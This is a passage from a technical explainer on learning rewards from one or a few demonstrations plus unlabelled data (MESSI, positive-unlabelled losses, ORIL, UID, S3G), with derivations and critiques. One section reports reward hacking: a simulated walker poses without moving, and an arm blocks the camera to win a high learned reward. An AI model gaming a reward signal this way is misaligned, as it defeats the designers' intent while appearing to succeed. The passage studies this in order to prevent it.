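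In this example, the penalty also narrows the reward gap between E and B, which is less welcome. B is so unlike the expert's drive, E, that the kernel gives the pair almost no weight in the penalty. But B's count lies on the same line as A's, four times as far from E, so with a linear reward the gap between E and B is always four times the gap between E and A. Narrowing the gap between E and A therefore narrows the gap between E and B in proportion.

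### The learning step

For the expert's log-likelihood, the gradient is the expert's count minus the model's count, as in the ordinary maximum-entropy method. For the penalty, write d for the difference f(ζ) − f(ζ′). The gradient of (θ·d)² is 2(θ·d)d, so

∇R(θ) = (1/n) Σ s(ζ, ζ′) (θ·d) d = 2Mθ

With one expert trajectory, a step up the objective is

θ ← θ + f(E) − f(π) − 2λMθ

where f(π) is the model's current feature count. (With several, the likelihood's gradient is larger by their number, and using the average as here only changes the scale of λ.)

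Anyone who implements the method should use this formula instead of the one Audiffren and colleagues print in the conference paper, which has two mistakes in its final term. First, the square is on the difference of the feature counts, inside the product with θ. This makes the term a single number, which can't be added to a vector of weights, and squaring the whole product instead would also give a single number. Second, the term has a plus sign, which would push the weights towards treating similar drives differently. The formula on their poster has both mistakes. *MESSI*, an earlier workshop paper by Audiffren, Valko and colleagues (2014), describes the update in words as a gradient step on the objective, so the mistakes are probably in the typesetting and not in the program that produced the results.

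With the corrected step, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Compute the feature count of every recorded trajectory, then the similarities and M. Pick a random θ.
2. Run the backward and forward passes of Ziebart and colleagues with the current θ to get the model's count f(π).
3. Update θ with the step above.
4. If the largest weight, ignoring signs, exceeds a limit θ_max, multiply all the weights by the same factor so that it equals θ_max.
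5. Return to step 2 until the chosen number of rounds is over.

The recorded trajectories don't change, so the learner needs to compute M only once. The backward pass takes most of the time, so adding unlabelled trajectories increases the running time very little.

The limit θ_max stops the weights from growing without bound, as in the example. If an expert often visits one feature and never another, the best weights tend towards plus and minus infinity, and the exponentials in the backward pass become too large for the computer. Audiffren and colleagues also scale the features so that every discounted feature count lies between 0 and 1. Scaling all the weights down by the same factor preserves the trade-offs between features but makes the policy more random, and a very small θ_max makes nearly all actions about equally likely. A designer can therefore set the limit according to how far they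 trust the demonstration. Audiffren and colleagues set λ to λ₀/θ_max, which keeps the strength of the penalty similar when the weights are at their limit, whatever the limit is.

At the maximum, the gradient is zero and f(E) − f(π) = 2λMθ. The plain maximum-entropy method matches the expert's feature counts exactly, but MESSI leaves a gap. In the example, the expert spends 4 minutes in the right lane and the model spends about 3.66. The gap is largest in the directions where similar recorded trajectories differ most, and Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee weakens by the same amount. This would not be worth accepting with a thousand demonstrations, but when there is only one, the expert's count includes the accidents of a single trip. A gap may then help if it is in the right place, which depends on the unlabelled drives.

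MESSI also inherits a weakness of the original passes, which are only approximate when chance affects the outcome of an action. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points this out and reports that exact passes learn better rewards. Audiffren and colleagues kept the original version because it takes little computation, and named a version with causal entropy as a natural next step.

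### One expert on a four-lane highway

The main experiment simulates driving on a busy four-lane highway. The car can move left, move right or stay in its lane. The four features are collisions, being off the road, being in the two left lanes and being in the two right lanes. The true reward heavily penalises collisions and leaving the road, and is the same for the left and right lanes. The expert avoids both dangers but happens to drive only on the left.

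The learner gets one expert trajectory and, by default, 20 unlabelled ones. Audiffren and colleagues generated the unlabelled drives from three rewards. One was the expert's own. The next penalised collisions and leaving the road less strongly, and the last did not penalise collisions at all. They combined these into three sources of data:

- the expert's reward and the milder one,
- the expert's reward and the one that ignores collisions,
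- the milder reward and the one that ignores collisions, with no expert-like drives at all.

By default, each of a mixture's two parts supplied about half of the drives. The upper limit was an ideal case in which all the unlabelled drives came from the expert's reward. The score was minus the expected number of collisions and off-road steps, averaged over 50 runs.

With either of the first two sources, MESSI did better than the maximum-entropy method, which used no unlabelled data, once at least 15% of the unlabelled drives (three out of 20) were expert-like. More unlabelled drives generally helped, though the improvement levelled off in some experiments. Audiffren and colleagues give the results as curves, without a table. The chart that varies the share of expert-like drives covers scores from −5 to −1, so the methods on it can differ by at most four collisions or off-road steps.

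When none of the unlabelled drives were expert-like, MESSI did worse than the method that ignored them, and adding more unlabelled drives made it worse still. Audiffren and colleagues describe the loss as slight. A user with a real archive would not know which case applied, because nobody has assessed what share of its drives are expert-like.

The strength of the penalty, λ, also mattered. When λ was too small, MESSI behaved like the ordinary method. When it was too large, the penalty flattened the reward and performance could fall, even in the ideal case. Choosing λ is hard in practice. The experimenters could compare settings because they knew the true reward. A user could instead hold back some expert trajectories and check which setting predicts them best, but this requires more than one demonstration.

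Audiffren and colleagues say that the unlabelled drives help because the demonstration was suboptimal. They say a better driver would also use the right-hand lanes when necessary, and the unlabelled data contained this information. It seems to reach the reward through the matrix M. Drivers with the expert's reward use both sides of the road but rarely crash. Their drives differ mostly in lane, so the penalty weakens the preference for the left that the learner would otherwise get from the single demonstration. If the unlabelled drives include many collisions, the penalty also weakens the collision weight, which the learner should keep.

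This account doesn't explain why MESSI gained from a mixture of careful drivers and drivers who ignore collisions, since collisions vary a great deal in that mixture. The highway kernel, with σ = 5, was probably too wide to treat careful and reckless drives as unrelated, which would have left the differences in their rewards unpenalized and explained the gain. If the four counts lie between 0 and 1, as the scaling implies, the squared distance between two drives is at most 4 and their similarity is at least exp(−0.4), or about 0.67. Every drive would then be fairly similar to every other, and the penalty would be roughly proportional to the variance of the rewards across the archive.

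Perhaps the program did not use the scaled counts. Audiffren and colleagues report that the weights eventually reached θ_max, which was 500. With scaled counts, the expert's data can move a weight by at most 1 in each round, so the default 100 rounds would not take it from a small starting value to 500. Either the counts or the step must have been larger. This matters because, with an almost flat kernel, the experiment would provide little evidence about whether similarity between trajectories is useful.

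Audiffren and colleagues did not compare MESSI with the ordinary method plus a plain penalty on ‖θ‖². Any penalty on large weights would have stopped the runaway growth in the three-trajectory example, and they note that the ordinary method may overfit once the weights reach the limit. They also observe that MESSI reduces to the ordinary method with this plain penalty if the kernel is narrow and the unlabelled trajectories cover all possibilities evenly. Some of the gain may therefore come simply from shrinking the weights, though the harm from the third source of data suggests that the direction of the shrinkage also matters.

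### Treating unlabelled drives as demonstrations

A simpler way to use the archive is to treat all of it as the expert's driving. The learner then fits the average behaviour of the archive, including the bad driving. When Audiffren and colleagues ran the ordinary maximum-entropy method on the expert's trajectory and the unlabelled ones together, performance suffered, even when half of the unlabelled drives were expert-like.

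A more careful version gives each trajectory a weight according to how expert-like it seems. The baseline that Audiffren and colleagues built for this follows expectation-maximization, a standard method for data with missing labels, which alternates between guessing the labels and refitting the model. It starts from an arbitrary reward and repeats two steps:

1. With the current θ, compute the probability P(ζ | θ) of every trajectory, labelled or not.
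2. Fit a new θ by maximising the log-likelihood of all the trajectories, with each one weighted by its probability from the first step.

They tried 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 gradient steps for each refit. All five versions of the baseline did worse than MESSI except in a few rounds. Early estimates of θ are poor, so the weights are poor too, and the next estimate builds on the error. Stopping while the baseline is ahead would require knowing the true reward, and SSIRL has the same problem.

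Audiffren and colleagues designed this baseline to illustrate the flaws of treating the problem as semi-supervised classification, and it is not a strong one. It weights each trajectory by P(ζ | θ), the probability that an expert would produce that exact trajectory. A better weight would be the probability that an expert produced it, which also depends on how likely other drivers were to do the same. An expert's drive through heavy traffic may have a low P(ζ | θ) only because there were many acceptable ways through. A fuller version would also model the other drivers and compare how likely each group was to produce the trajectory. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against this particular weighting than against expectation-maximization in general.

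According to Audiffren and colleagues, MESSI improves steadily, so a user can stop it at any round. This is an advantage over SSIRL, whose performance rose and then fell. Their evidence is curves averaged over many runs, which can rise smoothly even if some individual runs do not.

### The grid and the pit

The technical report that accompanies the paper describes two smaller experiments. In the first, an agent crosses a 16 × 16 grid divided into 64 blocks of four squares, and 30% of its moves go in a random direction. The true reward is negative in all but three blocks. The kernel uses no information about the task beyond the feature counts. The results mostly agree with those from the highway experiment, but the effect is small. In the chart that plots scores against the share of expert-like trajectories, all the scores lie between −1,300 and −1,250, a range of about 4%.

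The second experiment has a pit in the middle of a 6 × 6 grid. The agent must get from one corner to the opposite one without crossing the pit, and it can go round either way. There are three features, one for each edge and one for the pit. The expert demonstrates only the counter-clockwise route. Some of the unlabelled trajectories go round the pit in either direction, and the rest cross it.

For this task Audiffren and colleagues made a similarity function by hand. It ignores the feature counts and compares the number of turns:

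s(ζ, ζ′) = exp(−|turns in ζ − turns in ζ′|)

Both good routes go round the pit with one turn, so their similarity is 1. Because they use different edges, the penalty pulls the weights of the two edges together, and the learner can infer that the clockwise route is as good as the one it saw. A staircase through the middle of the pit has nine turns and a similarity to the good routes of about 0.0003, so the penalty barely raises the learned reward for crossing the pit.

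MESSI's advantage was larger here than in the other tasks. But Audiffren and colleagues chose the similarity function knowing that the good trajectories are exactly those that avoid the pit, and that these make a single turn, which is already nearly the whole solution. The Gaussian kernel on feature counts would have rated the two good routes as very different because they share hardly any squares, and the unlabelled clockwise trips would have been much less useful. Counting turns also doesn't fully separate good paths from bad ones. A path that runs along one edge, cuts straight across the pit and finishes along the opposite edge has only two turns, and its similarity to a good route is 0.37.

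### Knowledge that the data cannot check

The similarity function encodes prior knowledge about the reward in all three tasks, most plainly in the one with the pit. It assumes that some differences between trajectories don't matter much. The unlabelled trajectories have no rewards attached, so they can't be used to test this assumption and only determine where it applies.

Audiffren and colleagues recommend a hand-made similarity function when there is enough prior knowledge, and the Gaussian kernel otherwise. The kernel's results depend on the units of the features. Suppose the three drives of the earlier example are measured in half-minutes. E becomes (8, 0) and A becomes (6, 2), and their similarity falls from 0.37 to 0.02. The reward (0.5, −0.5) now gives the same totals as (1, −1) did before, but its penalty is about 0.024 instead of 0.492, a factor of 20 smaller, although only the units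 have changed.

Rare, harmful events are a harder case. Suppose two drives match in every respect except that one ends in a collision. Their feature counts differ by 1 in a single entry, so their kernel similarity is high. If w is the collision weight, the penalty from this pair is proportional to w², so a weight of −100 is penalised 10,000 times as heavily as a weight of −1. But a sensible reward for driving needs a large weight on collisions, even though that feature seldom varies. MESSI can still learn such a weight if the archive contains few such pairs, or if the designer knows beforehand that collisions matter and adjusts the kernel so that one collision makes two drives very different.

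Smoothing has removed a real part of the reward in at least one later experiment. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (2024) gave a maximum-entropy learner five sets of 50 trajectories on a grid, all heading right towards a goal by different paths. The ordinary method overfitted to the paths. A standard smoothness penalty, which limits how steeply the reward can change, produced a simpler reward but lost the increase from left to right that all the experts shared. This penalty applies directly to the reward function, not to pairs of trajectories, so the result doesn't carry over exactly to the 2015 method. But the danger is the same as in the three-trajectory example, where the smoothest reward function gave every drive the same reward.

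Published replications of MESSI and later projects that use it are hard to find, but two later papers use related penalties. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) penalises changes in reward between consecutive steps of a trajectory. It needs no similarity function because it treats consecutive steps as neighbours. *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (2026) applies a graph-Laplacian penalty to the actions that a policy chooses in neighbouring states of the expert's data, without learning a reward.

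The closest relative comes from training language models. Li, Fu and Guo (2026), in *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation*, take a group of eight answers to the same prompt, each with a score from a reward model, a network trained on human preferences. They then replace the scores r with smoothed scores x that minimise

‖x − r‖² + λ Σ s(i, j) (xᵢ − xⱼ)²

The second term is MESSI's pairwise penalty, with a Gaussian kernel, applied directly to the scores. It uses the reward model's internal representations of two answers to measure their similarity. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which one model judges another's answers against those of an older GPT-4, training with the smoothed scores raised the win rate by up to 6.3 percentage points.

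Li and colleagues also ran the kind of controls that the highway experiment lacked. Pulling all the scores in a group towards their average, regardless of similarity, made little difference. Taking the similarities from the language model being trained instead of the reward model gave a moderate improvement. When they shuffled the representations so that the similarities belonged to the wrong answers, every measure in that test was worse than with no smoothing.

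Their setting is easier than MESSI's in two ways. First, every answer already has a score, so smoothing only has to reduce noise, while MESSI's unlabelled drives have no scores. Second, the similarities come from a network that has learned from human judgements, while MESSI's designer has to choose the similarity function without evidence about what people value.

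## Unlabelled states as a mixture of success and failure

MESSI's designer has to specify which trajectories are alike. A classifier can instead learn which differences matter, but it needs both good and bad examples, and an expert supplies only good ones. A common shortcut is to treat all unlabelled states as bad. In *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, Xu and Denil argue that some of these states are successes, and they change the classifier's loss to allow for this.

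The unlabelled states come from the learner's own practice. The main examples are tasks with a recognisable outcome, such as a stacked block, so a demonstration counts as an example of success.

### How a discriminator comes to rely on irrelevant features

Adversarial imitation trains its discriminator D with all the learner's states as negative examples. In Xu and Denil's version, the learner's reward is −log(1 − D(s)). Suppose a robot arm is learning from camera images to stack a red block on a blue one. At first it rarely touches the blocks, so their position is enough to separate its images from the expert's, and the reward encourages stacking. Later, many of its attempts succeed, and the position of the blocks no longer separates these images from the expert's. D is still trained to separate them, so it learns to use any other difference, such as the lighting. A perfect stack then earns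 little reward because its shadows differ from those in the expert's images.

Xu and Denil looked for this effect in a task where the arm lifts a toy banana. The ordinary discriminator kept classifying its training demonstrations correctly. But as the learner improved, the discriminator classified fewer and fewer of the demonstrations held back from training as expert. Earlier remedies weakened the discriminator, for instance by shrinking the network or randomly distorting its images. Xu and Denil kept the distortions but also trained the discriminator to separate success from failure instead of expert from learner.

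### Deriving the loss

Let η be the class prior, the share of successes among the unlabelled states. The derivation uses four averages of the classifier's loss:

- E₊, the loss on the expert's states when the correct answer is "success"
- E₋, the loss on the same states if the correct answer were "failure"
- U₋, the loss on the unlabelled states if the correct answer were always "failure"
- F₋, the loss on the real failures, which nobody has picked out.

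With labelled failures, the quantity to minimise would be ηE₊ + (1 − η)F₋. The last term looks out of reach, but the unlabelled states consist of successes and failures in the proportions η and 1 − η. If the hidden successes look like the expert's states, then

U₋ = ηE₋ + (1 − η)F₋

and so (1 − η)F₋ = U₋ − ηE₋. Substituting this gives the positive-unlabelled risk:

ηE₊ + U₋ − ηE₋

The identity uses no labelled failures, but it holds only if the learner succeeds in the same way as the expert. It would not hold for a robot arm that had found its own way of stacking.

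Suppose a classifier gives the expert's states an 82% chance of success. Its logarithmic loss on them is about 0.2 if they count as successes and 1.7 if they count as failures. Suppose also that its loss on the unlabelled states is 1.0 when they count as failures. With η = 0.5, the risk is 0.5 × 0.2 + (1.0 − 0.5 × 1.7) = 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25. With η = 0.7, the term in brackets becomes 1.0 − 1.19 = −0.19, although a real average loss cannot be negative.

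Either η is too high or the samples are misleading. A large network can memorise the expert's states and make E₋ as big as it likes, which drives the risk far below zero without making the classifier any better. Xu and Denil therefore adopted a correction by Ryuichi Kiryo and colleagues:

ηE₊ + max(−β, U₋ − ηE₋)

The slack β was zero in all but one of their settings. In the example, this replaces −0.19 with zero and leaves a risk of 0.14. When the bracket falls below −β, the algorithm also takes a training step that raises it again. (Xu and Denil also print a version with the logarithms written out, but it seems to swap the expert's and the learner's data in the second term and drops the minus signs. The form above is the safer one to implement.)

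The reward −log(1 − D(s)) is also the loss for calling s a failure, so U₋ is the learner's average reward and E₋ is the expert's. With β = 0, the correction pushes the learner's average reward up whenever it is below η times the expert's. In the example with η = 0.7, the learner's average is 1.0 and the threshold is 1.19, so the next update to D pushes the average up. An ordinary discriminator that has learned to distinguish the learner from the expert by a shadow can reduce the learner's reward to almost zero.

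The loss doesn't determine which of the learner's states deserve the reward. Xu and Denil acknowledge that it only encourages the classifier to accept some proportion of the unlabelled states, and that the choice among them depends on what is easy for the network to learn.

With unlimited data, the new loss wouldn't change the order in which the classifier ranks states. Let p be how common a state is in the expert's data, and u how common it is in the unlabelled data. The best ordinary discriminator outputs p/(p + u), and the best positive-unlabelled one outputs ηp/u, capped at 1. Both rise with p/u, so they rank states identically apart from ties at the cap. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010) proved more generally, in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, that the best test for separating a labelled class from an unlabelled mixture is also the best test for separating it from the other class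 in the mixture, whatever the proportions. The advantage of the new loss must therefore come from how real networks behave on limited data, and from the size of the rewards, which matters because the learner adds them up.

### The class prior

The user has to supply η. Xu and Denil searched for the value that worked best, which was 0.25, 0.5 or 0.7 depending on the task and the method. In the lifting task, a low η made the classifier reject everything, including the expert's demonstrations, and a high η made it accept everything, including known failures. They note that η should rise as the learner improves, but they kept it fixed.

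With η = 0.5, the classifier accepted about half of the learner's states by the end of training. This is weak evidence of how often the learner succeeded, because the average of ηp/u over the unlabelled states is η for any value the designer enters, as long as the cap doesn't apply.

The data alone cannot determine η. Suppose the gripper is holding the block in 80% of the expert's images and 56% of the unlabelled ones. If η = 0.5, the hidden successes account for 40 of those 56 percentage points, and the remaining 16 require the gripper to be holding the block in 32% of the failure images. If η = 0.7, the successes account for all 56 points, and the gripper never holds the block in the failure images. Any η up to 0.7 fits the data perfectly, but higher values are impossible because the gripper would have to be holding the block in less than 0% of the failure images.

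The standard solution is to assume irreducibility, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced for this problem under another name. This means that the distribution of failures is not itself a mixture containing the distribution of successes. Under this assumption, the true η is the largest value that fits, which is 0.7 in the example. The survey *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018) lists several stronger assumptions that also work, including that successes and failures never overlap, or that some identifiable region, called an anchor set, contains only successes.

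Irreducibility is enough to determine η with unlimited data, but not with a finite sample. Blanchard and colleagues prove that, outside finite state spaces, no method can give a useful lower limit on η that is valid for every distribution, because failures may be arbitrarily hard to distinguish from successes. A sample can support the claim that at most 70% of the unlabelled states are successes, but not that at least 50% are. *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (2021) notes that estimates of η can converge arbitrarily slowly.

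If irreducibility is false, the usual estimators overestimate η. *Towards Mixture Proportion Estimation without Irreducibility* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) shows that the error is (1 − η)q, where q is the largest share of the failures that could have the same distribution as the successes. If the true η in the gripper example is 0.5, then q is 0.4 and the estimate is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. Nobody can check irreducibility directly without a sample of failures. Yao and colleagues reduce the error by moving a small part of the mixture into the positive class before estimating η.

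The assumption is plausible for stacking, since a finished stack appears only in successful attempts. If finished stacks fill 20% of the expert's images and 5% of the unlabelled ones, η is 0.25. The assumption is much less plausible for driving, where careful and careless drivers pass through most of the same states and no single state is enough to tell that a drive was good.

### The walker and the robot arm

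Xu and Denil tested the method on a simulated two-legged walker, which is a standard benchmark, and on two tasks with a simulated arm, lifting a banana and stacking blocks. They used 50 expert trajectories each for walking and lifting, and 200 for stacking. The reward was computed from camera images, but the policy had access to exact positions, which isolated the effect of the reward. Each result is averaged over five runs and plotted as a curve rather than listed in a table.

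All the methods came close to the expert on the walker task. In the lifting task, adversarial imitation without image distortion failed from the start. Adding distortion made it work, and adding the positive-unlabelled loss as well made it learn faster and come close to the expert. In the stacking task, the ordinary discriminator began to overfit after about 10 million steps. The positive-unlabelled loss did much better, though the learner still fell short of the best possible performance.

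They also ran a harder version of the lifting task, in which the irrelevant blocks on the table had a different shape in the demonstrations, so a discriminator could identify every expert image from those blocks alone. The positive-unlabelled loss still beat the ordinary one. A perfect classifier would have separated the two sets completely under either loss, so this gain probably comes from the minimum reward that the correction enforces. This result is the clearest evidence that the loss is useful as a regulariser even when its assumption about matching successes is false.

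### Marking where a reward model can be trusted

Xu and Denil use the same loss for a second problem. A reward model trained on a limited set of scored states may be badly wrong on other states, and a learner that maximises the model's output tends to exploit these errors. Their walker learned to pose as if walking while staying in place. In the stacking task, the arm learned to block the camera's view of the objects because the model gave such images a high score.

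Their solution is a second classifier that marks the states where the reward model is reliable. The scored states are the positive examples, since anyone can check there how well the model fits. The learner's own states are a mixture of reliable and unreliable ones, so they are the unlabelled data. The learner then receives

[D(s) > 0.5] · r(s)

where the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Outside the trusted region the reward is zero. The formula requires rewards that are never negative. If the model also gave penalties, the learner could escape them by moving to states where the model is unreliable.

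The scored trajectories came from saved versions of a policy at every stage of training, from random movement to expert performance. In the walker task, the policy soon stopped improving with the plain reward model. Taking the lowest prediction from several reward models helped at first, but performance then declined. In the lifting task, the trusted-region method did about as well as training on the true reward and better than all the alternatives. It also reached the best possible performance in the stacking task, whereas a version that treated the learner's states as unreliable improved at first and then deteriorated.

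The errors in the predicted reward explain the pattern. The unguarded model predicted too much reward, and the version with an ordinary discriminator predicted too little. At η = 0.5, the positive-unlabelled version had the smallest error and the best policy. With a much higher or lower η, it would presumably also tend to predict too much or too little reward, so the method depends on a well-chosen η.

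### ORIL: scoring an archive

In these experiments, the learner could practise as much as it liked. With an archive of recordings and no chance to practise, the unlabelled states have to train the policy as well. In *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, Konrad Żołna and colleagues at DeepMind introduced ORIL (offline reinforced imitation learning) for this case:

1. Train a reward model on the demonstrations and half of the archive, with the positive-unlabelled loss.
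2. Use the model to score every state, in the demonstrations and in the whole archive.
3. Train a policy on the scored recordings by offline reinforcement learning, which needs no further interaction.

The first step uses only half of the archive, which limits overfitting because the model would otherwise score the same states it trained on. In the third step, the policy copies a recorded action only if a critic, a network that predicts future reward, rates it above the policy's own choice.

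Żołna and colleagues tested ORIL on four tasks with a simulated arm. Each had 8,000 episodes, of which about a quarter were successful, and between 161 and 298 of the successes served as demonstrations. Two of the tasks show what each part of the method contributes (the numbers are average returns):

| Training method | Slide | Stack banana |
|---|---|---|
| Copy all episodes | 103 | 210 |
| Copy only the demonstrations | 181 | 129 |
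| Reward of 1 for demonstrations, 0 for the archive | 58 | 208 |
| Learned reward, archive treated as failures | 173 | 232 |
| Learned reward, positive-unlabelled loss (ORIL) | 214 | 257 |
| True reward | 312 | 300 |

Accounting for successes among the unlabelled states added 41 points in the first task and 25 in the second. An alternative method, which discourages the reward model from distinguishing the first ten images of a demonstration from those of any other episode, scored 224 and 178. In the sliding task, ORIL still scored far below the 312 achieved with the true reward.

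Żołna and colleagues set η to 0.5 throughout, about twice the share of successful episodes in the archive. At that setting, an ideal classifier gives the maximum score to any state at least twice as common in the demonstrations as in the archive, so it gives some good states the same score but keeps the rest of the ranking. This may be why the wrong η did little obvious harm.

In a separate set of nine control tasks, ORIL was best in five, level with copying all episodes in three and behind in one. The archive for four of these tasks was then doubled by adding poor episodes. In one walking task, ORIL's score hardly changed (829 before and 836 after), while the score from copying all episodes fell from 396 to 248. But in a humanoid running task, ORIL's score fell by 27%. These scores measure the policy, and the archive trains both the reward model and the policy, so we can't tell from them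 how much the reward itself improved.

### When the demonstrations are the mixture

ORIL and the methods of Xu and Denil assume that every demonstration is a success. *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Wang, Du and Xu, 2023) drops this assumption. Its method, UID, reverses the roles of the two datasets, treating the demonstrations as the unlabelled mixture and the learner's own behaviour as the labelled class. UID assumes that a share α of the demonstrations resembles the learner's current behaviour, and applies the same subtraction to estimate the loss on the rest.

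Early in training, the learner behaves badly, so the demonstrations that resemble its behaviour are mostly bad. Subtracting them leaves the good demonstrations, which earn the reward. As the learner improves, different demonstrations resemble its behaviour, so the target left after subtraction changes too.

The weakness of this process is that its objective reaches its optimum when the learner reproduces the whole set of demonstrations, good and bad, in the original proportions, as Wang and colleagues prove. They present this as a curriculum that begins with the best examples and gradually adds others. But a user who wants only the best behaviour would have to stop training before the learner starts imitating the bad examples. SSIRL had the same problem. Consistent with the theory, the discriminator's accuracy on the good demonstrations was high early in training and then declined.

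The method still helped in practice. On a simulated four-legged robot, with demonstrations from different stages of training, it raised the returns of two adversarial methods by 27% and 42%. Its improvement over the standard adversarial method was statistically significant at the 5% level in four of six tests. In one task with human operators, where only three of ten demonstrations were good, it did better than the four alternatives. A fixed α of 0.7 usually worked best, so this method also requires someone to choose a share.

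### Successors without a hand-set prior

Recent methods try to avoid choosing η, and the simplest don't use a classifier to separate the two datasets. *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations* (Dong, Omori and Ross, 2025) rewards each archived state according to how close it is to the nearest expert state, then trains a policy offline as ORIL does. In one test with a simulated hopping robot and a single demonstration, this scored 87, compared with 95 for the true reward and 66 for a more elaborate method that matches whole trajectories. The reward works less well with several demonstrations, and an online learner makes little or no progress unless the reward also accounts for the order of the states. *From Novelty to Imitation* (2025) also derives rewards from expert transitions alone, using a network trained to detect unfamiliar data, and reports results at least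 as good as those of earlier reward-free methods.

The drawback of this simplicity is that a distance to the expert treats all departures alike, so the method depends on which distance is chosen, much as MESSI depends on its similarity function.

Another option is to label some failures. Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, combine a few good trajectories, a few bad ones and a large unlabelled archive. They score each state and action by

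log(G/U) − w · log(B/U)

where G, B and U are how common the pair is in the good data, in the bad data, and in the archive and good data combined. The weight w determines how strongly the learner avoids bad behaviour. When w = 1, their objective is ordinary offline reinforcement learning with this score as the reward. Two ordinary classifiers estimate the ratios, so the method needs no class prior.

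Hoang and colleagues tested their method with one expert trajectory, ten bad ones, and an archive that contained 30 more expert trajectories. Across 18 datasets, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the expert 100, the method averaged 94.1. Without the bad trajectories it averaged 78.8, and the best earlier method that used only good and unlabelled data averaged 56.6. The bad examples came from the same source as most of the archive, so they were unusually representative of what the learner had to avoid. Real failures might be more varied, and they acknowledge that good labels for such failures may not be available.

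Xu and Denil had suggested using labelled failures too, as future work. If these failures are representative, they also remove the ambiguity in η, because all three distributions in the mixture identity are then observable. Labelled failures alone leave η ambiguous, just as labelled successes alone do. *SafeMIL* (2025) includes a baseline for that case, which uses a reversed positive-unlabelled loss with its own weight η that someone has to set.

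*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses differences between demonstrators. It assumes that each demonstrator mixes the same good and bad behaviour in different, unknown proportions. A network first learns to predict who produced each state and action. Behaviour typical of some demonstrators and rare in others is a clue to quality. The method alternates between scoring the behaviour using its current estimate of each demonstrator's share of good actions and re-estimating those shares from the scores.

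Swapping the two kinds of behaviour fits the data equally well, so the data alone cannot determine which is good. Pan and colleagues therefore ask an expert to check five state-action pairs, though checking one worked about as well. They also assume that anchor points exist, meaning pairs that are certainly good or certainly bad, for the same reason that η needs such an assumption. The resulting scores become a reward, −log(1 − score), which the learner maximises while the scores keep adapting to its behaviour. Even exact scores don't guarantee the right policy, because a learner may collect more reward by staying in the few best-scoring states than by doing the whole task. The paper's guarantee assumes that this doesn't happen.

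In the experiments, six artificial demonstrators each supplied 5,000 pairs, drawn from a good policy and a poor one. When their shares of good behaviour ranged from 10% to 90%, the method scored 6,085 on a simulated four-legged robot. Adversarial imitation scored 1,387 when trained on all the data and 5,660 when trained on only the good part. When the shares ranged from 5% to 15%, the demonstrators were harder to tell apart, and the estimated shares were off by an average of 3 to 13 percentage points, which can be as much as the shares themselves. On a two-legged walker, only 43% of the pairs that the first stage marked as good were good. Further training alongside the learner raised this to 92%.

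In the second stage, the method treats the best-scoring pairs as good, up to a fixed fraction of all pairs. Pan and colleagues set this fraction to the true average share of good behaviour, which was 50% in one experiment and 10% in the other. A user with real recordings would have to estimate that share.

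## A few scored states and many unscored ones

In the methods so far, a label records who produced a behaviour or whether it succeeded. Sometimes a designer can measure the reward itself, but only in some states. On a test track, sensors can record how close a car comes to each obstacle and how hard it brakes, and a formula turns these readings into a score for every state. A public road has no such sensors, so driving there is unlabelled, and the learner must extend the reward from the track to the road.

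This is an example of semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which an agent sees its reward on only some occasions but has to do well on all of them. Paul Christiano discussed it as a research direction in 2016, as did Dario Amodei and colleagues. In *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Finn, Yu and colleagues then gave what they describe as the first practical algorithm for it that works with large neural networks.

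### The agent's own runs as demonstrations

The algorithm is S3G, short for semi-supervised skill generalization. The agent can practise in a few labelled settings, where it can measure the reward, and in many unlabelled ones, where it can't. Finn and colleagues assume that the same reward applies everywhere and that both groups of settings come from the same distribution.

The obvious approach is regression: fit a network to the measured rewards, use it to score states in the unlabelled settings, and train a policy on those scores. S3G instead applies inverse reinforcement learning to the agent itself:

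1. Train a policy in the labelled settings on the measured reward plus a bonus for randomness. (The paper prints the bonus with a minus sign, which would penalise randomness, but the text describes a bonus.)
2. Record runs of this policy in the labelled settings. They serve as the demonstrations and are the first entries in a pool of runs.
3. Run a second policy in the unlabelled settings and add its runs to the pool.
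4. Update a reward network to make the demonstrations more probable under the maximum-entropy model.
5. Update the second policy to collect more of the learned reward, again with a bonus for randomness, and return to step 3.

The bonus in the first step matters for the inference because it trains the policy to maximise reward plus randomness. Such a policy behaves at least approximately as the maximum-entropy model assumes, though human drivers may not.

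Write R̂(ζ) for the learned reward of a trajectory, summed over its steps. The fourth step maximises

(average of R̂(ζ) over the demonstrations) − log Z

where Z adds up exp(R̂(ζ)) over all possible trajectories. Ziebart and colleagues could compute Z exactly in simple environments because they knew how actions lead to states. S3G doesn't know this, so it estimates Z as the average of

exp(R̂(ζ)) / q(ζ)

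over the pool, where q(ζ) is the probability that the policy behind ζ would produce it. Dividing by q keeps common trajectories from counting too much.

Suppose only two drives are possible, and exp(R̂) is 6 for one and 2 for the other, so Z is 8. A policy that takes the better drive three quarters of the time estimates Z as either 6/0.75 or 2/0.25. Both equal 8, so a single sample is enough. A policy that takes each drive half the time gives 12 or 4, which is right on average but noisy. The best policy for estimating Z is therefore the one that chooses drives in proportion to exp(R̂), which the fifth step trains.

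The inference treats the runs in the unlabelled settings as alternatives to the demonstrations. If the learned reward is too high for something that the second policy does and the demonstrations never do, the next update lowers it. However, S3G uses the measured rewards only in the first step, to produce good demonstrations, and does not use the direct evidence they provide after that.

The reward network may also learn to recognise the setting instead of the behaviour, because all the demonstrations come from labelled settings. If the observations included an obstacle's height, for example, the network might reward low obstacles regardless of behaviour. In three of the four experiments, the observations leave out the property that differs between settings, so the network can't use it directly.

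### S3G against regression

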